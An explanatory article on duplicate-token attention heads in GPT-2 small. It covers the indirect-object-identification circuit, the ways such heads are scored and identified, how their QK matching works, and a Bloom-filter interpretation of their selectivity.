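# Duplicate-token heads: how transformers detect repeated tokens

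## Attention heads, and the sentence task used to study them

Transformers, the neural networks behind most current language models, use attention heads to move information from one place in a text to another. Even a small model has over a hundred heads. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by the workings of its parts, sort heads into types by where they attend and what they copy from there. A duplicate-token head attends from a token, roughly a word, to earlier occurrences of the same token and passes on the fact that the later one is a repeat.

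*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the duplicate-token type in a study of GPT-2 small, the smallest of a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019. The researchers studied how the model predicts "Mary" rather than "John" as the next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Part of the answer was a pair of heads that link the second "John" to the first. The group of heads they traced, called a circuit, is the most studied language-model circuit in the literature, according to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024). Most of what is known about duplicate-token heads comes from this circuit.

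### Tokens and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000 items. A token can be a whole word or a fragment of one. It usually includes the space before a word, so a repeated word is not always a repeated token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Ralph", which is one token with a space in front but splits into "R" and "alph" without it.

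For each token, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream, which in GPT-2 small is a list of 768 numbers. It starts as the sum of two learned vectors, one for the token and one for its position in the text. The vector then passes through the layers, each of which consists of a set of attention heads followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each position separately. Heads and MLPs read from the stream and add their results back into it, so what an early layer writes stays available to all later layers unless a later component cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score per vocabulary entry, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

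### What one head computes

Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$ when it reaches a given head. The head has four learned matrices. Two of them produce a query for the current position and a key for every position $j$ that the head can attend to:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j$$

The dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of the head's internal size $d_h$ (64 in GPT-2 small), gives a score for each pair of positions. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights $a_{ij}$ that are positive and sum to one:

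$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over all positions up to and including the current one. The remaining two matrices determine what the head moves. It computes a value for each position, averages the values by the attention weights, and projects the result back to the full width of the residual stream:

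$$v_j = W_V x_j, \qquad h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$$

The layer adds up the outputs $h_i$ of all its heads and puts the total into the stream at position $i$. (GPT-2 also rescales each vector before a head reads it, a step called layer normalisation, which the formulas leave out.)

The softmax can put most of a head's attention on one token. The second "John" is the tenth token of the example sentence. If a head at that position had a score of 4 for the first "John" and 0 for each of the other nine positions (invented numbers), the first "John" would get a weight of $e^4/(e^4+9)$, or about 0.86, and the other nine positions would share the rest. With equal scores, every position would get 0.1.

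Because a head cannot read from later positions, the model cannot detect the repetition at the first "John", only from the second onward.

The four matrices enter the computation only in pairs. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, follow Elhage and colleagues in combining $W_Q$ with $W_K$ into one matrix, the QK circuit, and $W_V$ with $W_O$ into another, the OV circuit. The QK circuit determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit determines what it copies from there. Researchers can study the two separately because, with the attention weights held at recorded values, the head's output is a linear function of its input. For heads in the first layer, multiplying the QK matrix by the token embeddings on both sides gives a table with a score for every pair of vocabulary entries. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits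 for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025), which applies the Mary-and-John task to small models without MLPs, bases part of its analysis on such tables. An account of a duplicate-token head therefore describes both a QK circuit that gives a high score to an earlier copy of the current token and an OV circuit that writes something later heads can use as a sign of repetition.

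Attention weights are easy to over-interpret. A head that attends to "John" copies information from the residual stream at that position, and by the middle layers the vector there contains much more than the token's identity. The weights also don't measure the size of what the head moves. Elhage and colleagues note that when nothing in the text matches, heads sometimes attend to a default token whose value vector is small.

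### How one head feeds another

Heads in later layers read a residual stream that includes the outputs of earlier heads. An earlier head's output can change a later head's queries, keys, or values. Changing the queries or keys changes where the later head attends, while changing the values changes only the content it moves.

In the circuit for the Mary-and-John sentence, earlier heads affect the keys, queries and values of later heads. Previous-token heads attend to the token just before the current one. At the token after the first "John", they write to the residual stream, and this output affects the keys of induction heads. On a repeated token, induction heads attend to whatever followed its earlier occurrence. S-inhibition heads write at the end of the sentence and change the queries of the name mover heads, which copy a name to the output. Duplicate-token heads affect the S-inhibition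 heads mainly through the S-inhibition heads' values.

Two heads connected through values behave like one longer head. A duplicate-token head carries information from the first "John" to the second, and an S-inhibition head carries it from there to the end of the sentence. The S-inhibition head's output therefore depends on the position of the first "John", although the head hardly attends to that position. Its attention pattern alone doesn't show this dependence, which is why the study of these heads relies so much on interventions.

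### GPT-2 small and the sentence task

GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 in all. Each head's label gives its layer and then its position in that layer, both counted from zero, so head 3.0 is the first head of the fourth layer.

The task goes by the name of indirect object identification, or IOI. Four positions of the prompt matter, and their labels recur throughout the literature:

| Label | Token in the example | What it is |
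|---|---|---|
| IO | Mary | the recipient's name, the right answer |
| S1 | John (first) | the subject's first mention |
| S2 | John (second) | the subject's second mention |
| END | to | the last token, where the model predicts the next one |

Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates. They filled in the names from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects from a list of 20 common words. Every name, place and object is one token long. Each template has two versions, one with the recipient's name first and one with the subject's name first, so a model that always copied the first name would be right only half the time. According to *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023), the rule that works is to find the two names, detect the repeated one, and predict the other.

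The *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the TransformerLens interpretability library, gives a reason to expect the detection to happen at S2 rather than END. At END, an attention weight of 0.3 on each of two Johns adds up to the same output as a weight of 0.6 on a single John, so a head there is poorly suited to counting them. At S2, a head only has to establish whether the current token has an earlier copy.

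### Logit difference, knockout, path patching

Nearly all the evidence about this circuit comes from three tools. One is logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, which measures how well the model does the task. In the tutorial's first example, a sentence about John, Mary and a bottle of milk, "Mary" has a logit of 18.09 and "John" one of 15.35. The difference of 2.74 makes "Mary" about 15 times as probable, 70.1% against 4.5%. Wang and colleagues found an average difference of 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of cases. The average probability of the right name was only 49%, since words like "the" or "them" can also follow. Logit difference leaves these words out and compares only the two names. It ranges from 1.72 to 5.77 across the tutorial's eight prompts, partly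 because GPT-2 small gives some names higher logits whatever the sentence. Running each pair of names in both roles cancels this bias.

A knockout removes a component to measure how far the logit difference falls. Wang and colleagues replaced the component's output with its average over a reference set of prompts (mean ablation). Setting the output to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later layers depend on its usual average level. The reference prompts use the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Anna and Peter went to the store, David gave a drink to". To knock out head 3.0 at S2, for instance, one replaces its output there with its average output at the same position in these prompts.

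The choice of reference set matters for duplicate-token heads because averaging removes what varies across the set and keeps what is constant. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so an average over IOI prompts would preserve that information even though the knockout should remove it. If the reference prompts use three different names, the knocked-out head contributes what it typically contributes when there is no duplicate.

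Path patching is narrower. A knockout changes what every later component receives, whereas path patching changes what one component sends to another and leaves its other connections alone. It needs two prompts, the original and a counterpart with three random names, and goes as follows:

1. Run the model on both prompts and record the output of every head.
2. Run the original prompt again with all heads frozen at their original outputs, except the sender, which gets its output from the counterpart. The MLPs recompute as usual.
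3. Note what the receiver would now take in.
4. Run the original prompt a last time with only the receiver's input changed to that value, and measure the logit difference.

Freezing the other heads ensures that the change reaches the receiver directly or through MLPs, and not through a third head. Wang and colleagues averaged each measurement over more than 200 pairs of prompts. When head 3.0 is the sender and the values of the S-inhibition heads are the receiver, a fall in logit difference means that the choice of name depends on what head 3.0 passes to them. The fall alone does not show what information was passed, because the counterpart sentence has different names as well as no repeat. Further experiments are needed to separate the effects of these two changes.

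### The circuit in outline

With these tools Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, looking first for heads that directly affect the logits, then for heads that affect those, and so on back to the early layers. They found 26 heads that work in three stages. In layers 0 to 6, duplicate-token and induction heads detect at S2 that the subject's name has occurred before. In layers 7 and 8, S-inhibition heads carry this information from S2 to END, where it makes the name mover heads attend less to the subject's name. In layers 9 to 11, the name mover heads attend to the other name, with an average weight of 0.59, and copy it to the output. Two heads instead lower the score of the name they attend to; Wang and colleagues speculate that this protects the model against confident mistakes.

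| Type | Heads | Role in the IOI prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 3.0, and less sharply 0.10 | attend from S2 to S1 |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | attend from the token after S1 to S1 |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9, and less sharply 5.8, 5.9 | attend from S2 to the token after S1 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | attend from END to S2 |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | attend from END to IO and raise its score |
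| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | attend from END to names and lower their score |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | copy names when the name movers are out of action |

A simpler experiment supports this order of stages. The TransformerLens tutorial takes pairs of prompts that differ only in the name at S2, so that their correct answers are swapped, and transplants the residual stream from one run into the other, one position and one layer at a time. In the early layers, only a transplant at S2 restores the original answer. Around layers 7 and 8, where the S-inhibition heads are, the effect moves to END.

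When Wang and colleagues knocked out everything outside the circuit, the logit difference stayed within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit's 26 heads kept 87% of the performance. But Miller and colleagues show that such scores vary widely with seemingly harmless details of the method. They also note that Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by knocking out whole heads.

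Knocking out all three name movers at once lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads took over the copying. A small effect from a knockout is therefore weak evidence that a head is inactive.

The circuit also leaves out the MLPs, although the task needs them. Knocking out the first MLP reverses the sign of the logit difference. Knocking out any one of the eleven later MLPs has little effect, but knocking out all eleven together lowers the difference to −1.1, so the model gives the subject's name the higher score.

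## What counts as a duplicate-token head

In the text "A B A", a duplicate-token head attends from the second A to the first. *Talking Heads* (2024) gives this definition, which covers only attention, and calls the type well established. Wang and colleagues named the type after its attention pattern, but also hypothesised that such a head copies the position of the earlier token to the current one. By that description, a head must find the earlier copy, write information about it and pass the result to later heads. Attention is the easiest part to measure, and later lists of duplicate-token heads are based mainly on it.

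Researchers were sorting heads by what they attend to before the name "duplicate-token head" existed. Balogh (2026), in *The Anxiety of Influence*, traces the practice to a 2019 study of Google's language model BERT. In that study, Clark and colleagues found individual heads that specialise in grammatical relations, including coreference, the link between two mentions of the same person or thing. When a text repeats a name, a coreference head can look just like a duplicate-token head, because the earlier mention is also an earlier copy. The two kinds of head should attend differently when a doctor is later called "she", since the mentions share no token, and when a story has two people called John, since the matching names refer to different people. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues described induction heads, which also depend on an earlier copy of the current token.

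### The duplicate score

Wang and colleagues tested their candidates on text without meaning. They drew 100 tokens at random from GPT-2's vocabulary and showed the model the same 100 tokens twice in a row. With $a_{ij}$ for the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$, as before, the duplicate score $D$, the induction score $I$ and the previous-token score $P$ of a head are averages over this sequence of 200 tokens:

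$$D = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=101}^{200} a_{i,\,i-100}, \qquad I = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=101}^{200} a_{i,\,i-99}, \qquad P = \frac{1}{199}\sum_{i=2}^{200} a_{i,\,i-1}$$

Each token in the second half has its earlier copy 100 places back, so $D$ is the average attention to that copy. The token that followed the copy is 99 places back, and the previous token is 1 place back. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) uses the same duplicate score, the attention to the token one sequence length back.

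In random text, little besides repetition would make a head attend to one token over another. *Some common confusion about induction heads*, a post about a related type of head, explains that repetition is one of the few things a model can use to predict the next token in such text. The post calls the resulting definition behavioural, as opposed to a mechanistic definition based on how the head computes its output, and notes that the test text is unlike anything in the training data. Both points apply equally to the duplicate score.

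A sequence of five tokens shown twice, p q r s t p q r s t, is short enough to work through by hand. The earlier copy is now 5 places back, the token after it 4 places back, and the previous token 1 place back:

| Token in the second half | Duplicate score reads attention to | Induction score reads attention to | Previous-token score reads attention to |
|---|---|---|---|
| p (position 6) | p (1) | q (2) | t (5) |
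| q (7) | q (2) | r (3) | p (6) |
| r (8) | r (3) | s (4) | q (7) |
| s (9) | s (4) | t (5) | r (8) |
| t (10) | t (5) | p (6) | s (9) |

Suppose a head gives the five positions in the duplicate column weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8 (invented numbers). Its duplicate score is the average, 0.8. The weights at each position sum to one, so an average of 0.2 is left for all other positions, and the induction score is at most 0.2. The previous-token score can be higher because it also includes the first half, where no token has an earlier copy and the head has to attend to something else.

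A head that spread its attention evenly would have a duplicate score of 0.13 on this short sequence but only 0.007 on the full 200 tokens, so even a modest score on the longer sequence is well above chance.

A high score still does not prove that the head compares tokens. In this test the copy is always the same distance away, so a head that attended exactly 100 places back, whatever token was there, would score a perfect 1. Repeating the test with sequences of other lengths would rule this out.

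The detector in the interpretability library TransformerLens does not have this weakness (*Coverage for transformer_lens/head_detector.py*, 2026). For any text, it marks every earlier position that holds the same token as the current one. It leaves out the current position, which would always match. Shifting this pattern one place to the right gives the induction pattern. The default score is the share of the head's total attention that falls on marked positions. In a doubled random sequence, the first half has no marked positions but still counts towards the total, so even a perfect duplicate-token head scores at most 0.5. Scores from this detector are therefore not comparable with those of Wang and colleagues.

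### Heads 3.0 and 0.1, and the fuzzy head 0.10

On the random sequences, heads 3.0 and 0.1 had two of the three highest duplicate scores in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues took this as evidence that the two heads do the same thing outside the Mary-and-John task. The result is good evidence that the attention pattern does not depend on names or grammar.

However, the ranking doesn't show the large gap between the scores. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, repeated the test with 128 sequences and published the scores. Head 0.5 scored 0.703, head 3.0 scored 0.660 and head 0.1 scored 0.133. No other head scored above 0.045. Yamagiwa and colleagues drew tokens only from the first 20,000 vocabulary entries, which tend to be more common, whereas Wang and colleagues used the whole vocabulary.

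Wang and colleagues found head 0.10 when they looked for heads that affect the keys of the S-inhibition heads rather than their values. It had a positive effect, as did the two less sharp induction heads, 5.8 and 5.9. Wang and colleagues called head 0.10 a "fuzzy" duplicate-token head because it attends from S2 to S1 but also gives some weight to the tokens in between.

Head 0.10 does not show up as a duplicate-token head on random tokens. Wang and colleagues then inspected its attention on ordinary web text by eye. The head attends strongly to the current token, and when that token is a name that has occurred before, it also attends to the earlier occurrence, but only over a short range. Either the preference for names or the short range could explain the result on random tokens, where few tokens are names and every copy is 100 places away. Wang and colleagues did not separate the two explanations.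 *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that when both names in the prompt are repeated, heads 0.1 and 0.10 attend equally to the first mention of each, so 0.10 does not respond only to the subject's name.

The random-token test alone would exclude head 0.10, but the circuit depends on it. The circuit on its own has a logit difference of about 3.1. When Wang and colleagues also knocked out its three duplicate-token heads, the difference fell to 0.60. Keeping only head 0.1 of the three gave 1.90, keeping only 0.10 gave 1.66, and keeping only 3.0 gave 1.05. So on this task head 0.10 restores more of the performance than head 3.0, which passes the test easily. These figures come from a model with most of its heads disabled, and the full model may depend on the three heads in different proportions.

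### Five candidates

Different studies of GPT-2 small give different lists, and between them they name five main candidates:

| Head | Place in the circuit of Wang and colleagues | Duplicate score, random tokens (Yamagiwa and colleagues) | Attention to the current token itself (Yamagiwa and colleagues) | Attention to the earlier copy, short sentences (Balogh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | duplicate-token | 0.133 | 0.918 | 0.48 |
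| 0.5 | none | 0.703 | 0.639 | 0.45 |
| 0.10 | duplicate-token, fuzzy | not in the top ten | 0.235 | not given |
| 1.11 | none | 0.030 | 0.900 | 0.48 |
| 3.0 | duplicate-token | 0.660 | 0.163 | 0.28 |

The first two columns of results come from the same random sequences. The last column comes from sentences such as "The doctor examined the patient and the doctor prescribed medicine", in which the second "doctor" is six tokens after the first. Balogh treats heads 0.1, 0.5 and 1.11 as filters that test whether a token has already appeared. Balogh disputes that head 3.0 belongs with them, ranking it 50th of the 144 heads by duplicate score.

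*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) instead uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal vectors down into many features, each active on only a few inputs. The study labels heads by what their features respond to. Nine of ten features for head 0.5 fit the duplicate-token type, as did eight of ten for head 3.0. The study also lists head 4.7 as a weak or non-standard example. Its entry for the first layer does not include 0.1 or 0.10.

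Head 0.5 is on all of these later lists but not in the original circuit. The 2022 figure from Wang and colleagues already shows a high score for 0.5 and a low one for 0.10, as Yamagiwa and colleagues point out when they replace 0.10 with 0.5. But the circuit included only heads that matter for one task, and path patching found that 0.5 had no large direct effect on the S-inhibition heads. If duplicate-token heads are defined by their attention alone, head 0.5 is the clearest one in the model.

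Head 0.1's ranking depends on how one treats attention to the current token. A head whose QK circuit gives a high score to identical tokens will also match the current token with itself. Head 0.1 puts 92% of its attention on the current token on average, and none of this counts toward the duplicate score. But of the total weight of 16.4 that it puts on other tokens over the 200 positions, 13.3, or about four-fifths, goes to the earlier copy. The same calculation gives about two-fifths for head 3.0, because in the first half of the sequence, where there are no copies, it attends mostly to tokens other than the current one.

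The TransformerLens detector has an option to ignore attention to the current token. With the option off, the figures from Yamagiwa and colleagues imply scores of roughly 0.07 for head 0.1 and 0.33 for head 3.0. With it on, they imply 0.81 and 0.39, which reverses the order. Both settings are valid, but the first measures how much of a head's total attention goes to duplicates, while the second measures how much of its attention to other tokens does.

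Distance probably explains some of the remaining disagreement. Head 1.11 gives the earlier copy a weight of 0.48 in the short sentences and 0.03 in the random sequences, and for head 0.1 the weight falls from 0.48 to 0.13. For head 3.0 it rises from 0.28 to 0.66. But the sentences are also grammatical English, unlike the random sequences, and a proper comparison would vary one thing at a time. The random-token test has only one distance and one earlier copy per token. Ordinary text repeats some words many times, and a head may then divide its attention among the copies.

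A head's score on random tokens also doesn't measure what else the head does. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) describe an early-layer head in Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 3.5 that attends from a newline to the previous newline. The head is attending to an earlier copy of the same token, but it uses this to work out how long the current line is. It also connects the parts of long words and the two tokens of years such as 1776, attending from "776" to "1". They conclude that a head's behaviour across ordinary text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. Claude Haiku 3.5 is much larger than GPT-2 small, but the duplicate score doesn't guard against the same mistake of judging a head by a narrow task there.

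### Types that look similar

Previous-token heads attend by position, regardless of what the token is. The clearest case in GPT-2 small is head 4.11, which has a previous-token score of 0.988 according to Yamagiwa and colleagues. The attention of a previous-token head can look like that of a duplicate-token head only when a word occurs twice in a row, as in "that that", because the previous token is then also the earlier copy.

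Induction heads are more similar to duplicate-token heads. At the second r in the example sequence, a duplicate-token head attends to the first r, while an induction head attends to the s after it. The scores separate the types well in practice. In GPT-2 small, Balogh found three membership-testing heads in layers 0 and 1, 11 previous-token heads in layers 2 to 6, and 16 induction heads in layers 5 to 11, with no head in two groups.

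Another related type is the identity head, which attends to the current token itself. Yamagiwa and colleagues classify head 4.7 as an identity head, while the sparse-autoencoder study calls it a weak duplicate-token head. A head that loosely matches identical tokens could be given either label, depending on whether the text contains an earlier copy of the current token.

Copy suppression, the behaviour of head 10.7, is easily mistaken for duplicate detection because it also involves earlier copies of a token. A duplicate-token head attends to earlier copies of the current token, whereas head 10.7 attends to earlier copies of a token that previous layers already favour as the next one, and lowers that token's score. In "All's fair in love and war", the model without head 10.7 predicts "love" again after "and". Head 10.7 attends from "and" back to "love" and lowers the score for "love". A duplicate-token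 head at "and" would have no earlier copy to attend to.

The last token of the Mary-and-John sentence, "to", also occurs earlier, in "went to the store". A duplicate-token head at the last token would attend to the earlier "to", but head 10.7 attends to "Mary", the name that the model is about to predict.

On repeated random tokens, copy suppression raises a head's induction score but not its duplicate score. At the second r in the example, the model's induction heads predict s. Head 10.7 then attends to the earlier s at position 4, where an induction head also attends. Yamagiwa and colleagues find an induction score of 0.367 for head 10.7, the tenth highest in the model. Despite the similar attention patterns, the heads have opposite effects on the output. Wang and colleagues found that on such sequences the negative name mover heads, which include 10.7, lower the score of the correct next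 token, while the induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 raise it.

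## How a head finds an earlier copy of the current token

A head in the first layer reads nothing but the sum of a token vector $e_i$ and a position vector $p_i$. Write $M = W_Q^\top W_K$ for its QK matrix. Leaving layer normalisation aside, the score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is a sum of four terms:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\left(e_i^\top M e_j + p_i^\top M p_j + e_i^\top M p_j + p_i^\top M e_j\right)$$

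The term $e_i^\top M e_j$ depends only on the two tokens the head compares. Its values for all pairs of vocabulary entries form a table whose diagonal holds each token's score with itself. If every diagonal entry is far above the rest of its row, an earlier position gets a high score exactly when it holds the same token as the current one. *Copy Suppression* (2023), a study of head 10.7, uses the term "same matching" for such a matrix and credits it to Elhage and colleagues.

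RASP, a programming language whose operations imitate a transformer's, can express the ideal form of this test. For each position, the expression `select(tokens, tokens, ==)` marks only the positions that hold the same token. A second operation then averages evenly over the marked positions.

A trained head can only approximate this. It compares tokens using 64 numbers for each, and some of the 50,000 tokens will have similar numbers. The score is also a dot product, which measures degrees of similarity. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) describes a small model trained on number sequences, where the vectors do not stand for separate words. In its second layer, the QK matrices are close to the identity matrix. The heads there attend to every other vector in the sequence, starting with the current one, because those vectors resemble it, even if no token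 repeats.

*Copy Suppression* also describes a way to check a head's table directly. Each entry is computed with one token's vector as the query and another's as the key, and the diagonal entry is then ranked within its row. For head 10.7, the results were evidence that the head does more than match identical tokens. Wang and colleagues wanted to run a similar check on the duplicate-token heads, to see whether the QK matrix acts as a "collision detector", but omitted it for lack of time. Most of what is known about how these heads match tokens therefore comes from their attention patterns.

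### The current token also matches itself

Because the current token always matches itself, an equality test never comes back empty.

Take six tokens, p q r s t q, and a head that gives a score of 5 to equal tokens and 0 to all others. At the second q, two positions score 5 (the earlier q and the current one) and four score 0. Each q gets a weight of

$$\frac{e^5}{2e^5 + 4} \approx 0.49$$

and the other four tokens share the remaining 0.01. If the last token were u instead, only the current position would score 5, and its weight would be

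$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + 5} \approx 0.97$$

When a token repeats, about half of the head's attention moves from the current token to the earlier copy. With two earlier copies, the current token and both copies would each get 0.33 of the attention.

Real heads come close to this in the short sentences Balogh used, where heads 0.1, 0.5 and 1.11 gave the earlier copy between 0.45 and 0.48 of their attention. An even split with the current token would explain all three numbers, though Balogh does not report how much attention the current token received.

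In a longer text, a score of 5 is too low to keep most of the attention on matching tokens. With 199 earlier tokens, none of them a copy, the current token would get only 43% of the attention, and the rest would be spread over tokens that do not match. Head 0.5 gives non-matching tokens far less. In the random sequences of Yamagiwa and colleagues, it gave the current token an average weight of 0.639 over all 200 positions and gave the earlier copy 0.703 in the second half. The weights at each position sum to one, so the current token received at most 0.297 on average in the second half, and therefore at least 0.98 in the first half, where no token has an earlier copy. If all non-matching tokens scored the same, that would require a gap of nearly 8 between the scores of equal and unequal tokens.

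First-layer heads may produce such gaps more easily. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that the QK matrices of GPT-2 small tend to be largest in layer 0 and shrink with depth, and larger matrices produce larger differences between scores.

### Nearby and distant copies

In the same figures, head 0.5 attends more to the earlier copy than to the current token. The copy, 100 places back, received 0.70 of the attention and the current token less than 0.30, so the copy's score must have been higher by about 0.9. Because the two tokens are identical, this difference must come from position, the only other input to a first-layer head.

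The position term $p_i^\top M p_j$ can make a head prefer some copies to others. Suppose it lowers the score by $\lambda d$, where $d$ is the distance between the two positions. The softmax turns differences in scores into ratios of weights, so a copy at distance $d$ gets $e^{-\lambda d}$ times the weight of the current token. Ignoring tokens that don't match, if $\lambda = 0.02$ and equal tokens are at distances 0, 50 and 100, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With $\lambda = 0$, each would get a third.

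Head 0.1 behaves like the first case. Its attention to earlier copies decays roughly exponentially with distance, so in practice it finds only nearby ones. In the random sequences, it gave a copy 100 tokens back a weight of 0.133 and the current token about 0.85, so the copy's score was nearly 2 lower. In Balogh's sentences, where the copy is about six tokens back, the copy and the current token seem to have had roughly equal weight. A drop in the copy's score of 0.02 per token would fit both measurements, although they come from very different texts.

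Head 0.5 is closer to the second case and to the RASP selector. It spreads its attention almost evenly over all copies in the text, and distance has only a small effect. The exceptions are some very common tokens, such as the full stop, the comma and "and", which it seems to treat as one group. The short-range head 0.10 gives only about a quarter of its attention to repeats.

Spreading attention evenly is a disadvantage when a word is frequent. If "the" has occurred nine times before, a head like 0.5 gives each earlier "the" about a tenth of its attention, and its output is an average over nine places. A head like 0.1 would give most of the weight to the latest occurrences and carry information about where those were. The Mary-and-John sentence has only one earlier copy, at most eight tokens back in the usual example, so both heads should find it. In path patching experiments, however, 0.1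 matters to the S-inhibition heads and 0.5 hardly does, so the difference must lie in what the two heads write or in which later heads can read it.

### Duplicate-token heads as Bloom filters

Balogh's single-author preprint is the most detailed study of how selective the matching is. Balogh measures the heads' attention on constructed and natural text but does not analyse their QK weights. The central comparison is with the Bloom filter, a data structure that Burton Bloom proposed in 1970 for testing whether an item belongs to a set without storing the set.

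A Bloom filter is an array of $m$ bits, all zero at first. To add an item, one runs it through $k$ hash functions, each of which picks one place in the array, and sets those bits to one. To look an item up, one checks its $k$ places. If any of them is still zero, the item was never added. If all are one, it probably was, but other items may have set the same bits by chance. The filter never misses an item, but it gives false positives, and it gives more of them as it fills up. After $n$ items the rate is about

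$$p \approx \left(1 - e^{-kn/m}\right)^k$$

A head that reliably attends to repeats, and sometimes attends to tokens that merely resemble the current one, has a similar profile of errors.

For the basic measurement, Balogh wrote 100 sentences in three versions. One version repeats a content word such as "doctor", one replaces the second occurrence with a synonym such as "physician", and one has no such repeat. Selectivity is the average attention from a repeated word to its first occurrence, divided by the average attention from an unrepeated word to a random earlier position. Head 0.1 averaged 0.478 and 0.003, a ratio of 146. Heads 0.5, 1.11 and 3.0 had ratios of 74, 53 and 51, and the next highest ratio in the model was 2.7. A model with the same architecture and random weights had no highly selective heads.

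Heads 0.1, 0.5 and 1.11 missed no repeated tokens, and head 3.0 missed one in 238. Balogh's criterion is lenient, counting a miss only when a head puts less than 0.01 of a repeated token's attention on its first occurrence.

| Head | Selectivity, short sentences | Selectivity, Wikipedia text | Attention to a near miss, relative to an exact repeat | False positives, 5 distinct tokens | False positives, 180 distinct tokens |
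|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 146 | 49 | 44% | 1.3% | 4.0% |
| 0.5 | 74 | 54 | 17% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| 1.11 | 53 | 23 | 50% | 62.7% | 100% |
| 3.0 | 51 | 15 | 53% | 100% | 100% |

Balogh tested near misses with 100 target words, putting each into a fixed sentence frame ("The chapter was noted and the chapter was confirmed") and replacing the second occurrence with other words at ten levels of similarity to the target. Similarity is the cosine between two words' vectors in GPT-2's embedding table, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. For "chapter", the word at 0.9 is "sections", the one at 0.5 is "trilogy" and the one at 0.1 is "sulfur". Attention to the target fell smoothly as similarity decreased in all four heads. At a similarity of 0.9, head 0.5 still gave the target more than 0.1 of its attention in 37% of cases, against 58% for head 0.1 and 85% for head 1.11. At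 a similarity of 0.5, head 0.5 never did, while head 1.11 still did in 17% of cases.

Balogh interprets this as locality-sensitive hashing, a technique in which similar items tend to land in the same bucket, and describes the heads as filters with different tolerances. But any score based on a dot product falls off smoothly with similarity, so the result alone does not favour a filter over an ordinary approximate match. Under either interpretation, the measurements distinguish head 0.5, which is close to a true equality test, from head 1.11, which responds to a neighbourhood of related words. The similarity scale suits the two first-layer heads best because they read the embeddings almost directly, whereas head 3.0 reads a stream that three layers have already changed.

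Balogh's capacity experiment tests the Bloom filter formula. Balogh fixed the text at 200 tokens and varied the number of distinct tokens from 5 to 180, filling the remaining places with filler. Five new probe tokens followed, and a probe counted as a false positive if it gave more than 0.1 of its attention to earlier tokens. Head 1.11's false-positive rate rose from 62.7% with 5 distinct tokens to 97.3% with 20 and 100% from 50 onwards. The formula fits these rates with $m \approx 5$ and $k = 0.86$, and Balogh reports an $R^2$ of 1.0.

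That fit is weaker evidence than it looks. Three of the five measurements are at 100%, where any saturating curve would put them, so the formula's two adjustable parameters had to match only two informative points. A real Bloom filter also has a whole number of hash functions, and at least one. Balogh compared the formula with rival explanations, including "softmax dilution", in which many small weights on non-matching tokens add up, but the comparison used data on head 3.0 that Balogh later judged to be confounded. Dilution is a serious candidate for head 1.11. In the random sequences of Yamagiwa and colleagues, this head gave on average 0.900 of its attention to the current token and so 0.1 to all others combined, which is Balogh's threshold. A slight increase in stray attention could push most probes past that threshold.

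Heads 0.1 and 0.5 do not fit the formula. A 64-bit filter, with one bit for each of the head's internal dimensions, would have a false positive rate above 94% after 180 items, but head 0.5's rate never exceeded 0.7%. Balogh leaves the mechanism open. Part of the explanation is that an attention head computes a separate key for each earlier token and compares the query with every key, so its memory grows with the text instead of being compressed into a fixed array. The head is limited by the gap between its scores for matching and non-matching tokens. To keep the total weight on 199 non-matching tokens under 0.1, that gap has to be at least 7.5, which agrees well with the figure of nearly 8 from the random sequences.

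The heads are also selective on ordinary text. On 761 Wikipedia passages containing 35,998 pairs of first and second occurrences, all four attended far more to the repeat than to other tokens, while control heads from the same layers had an average ratio of 0.6. The ratios are lower than in the constructed sentences, which Balogh attributes to function words such as "the" and "of". Balogh's three membership-testing heads also respond to repeated words that are not names, giving them an average attention of 0.276, compared with 0.099 for the other heads among the top 15 by duplicate score. The 0.276 is more useful than the comparison, because the other heads are weaker duplicate-token heads by construction.

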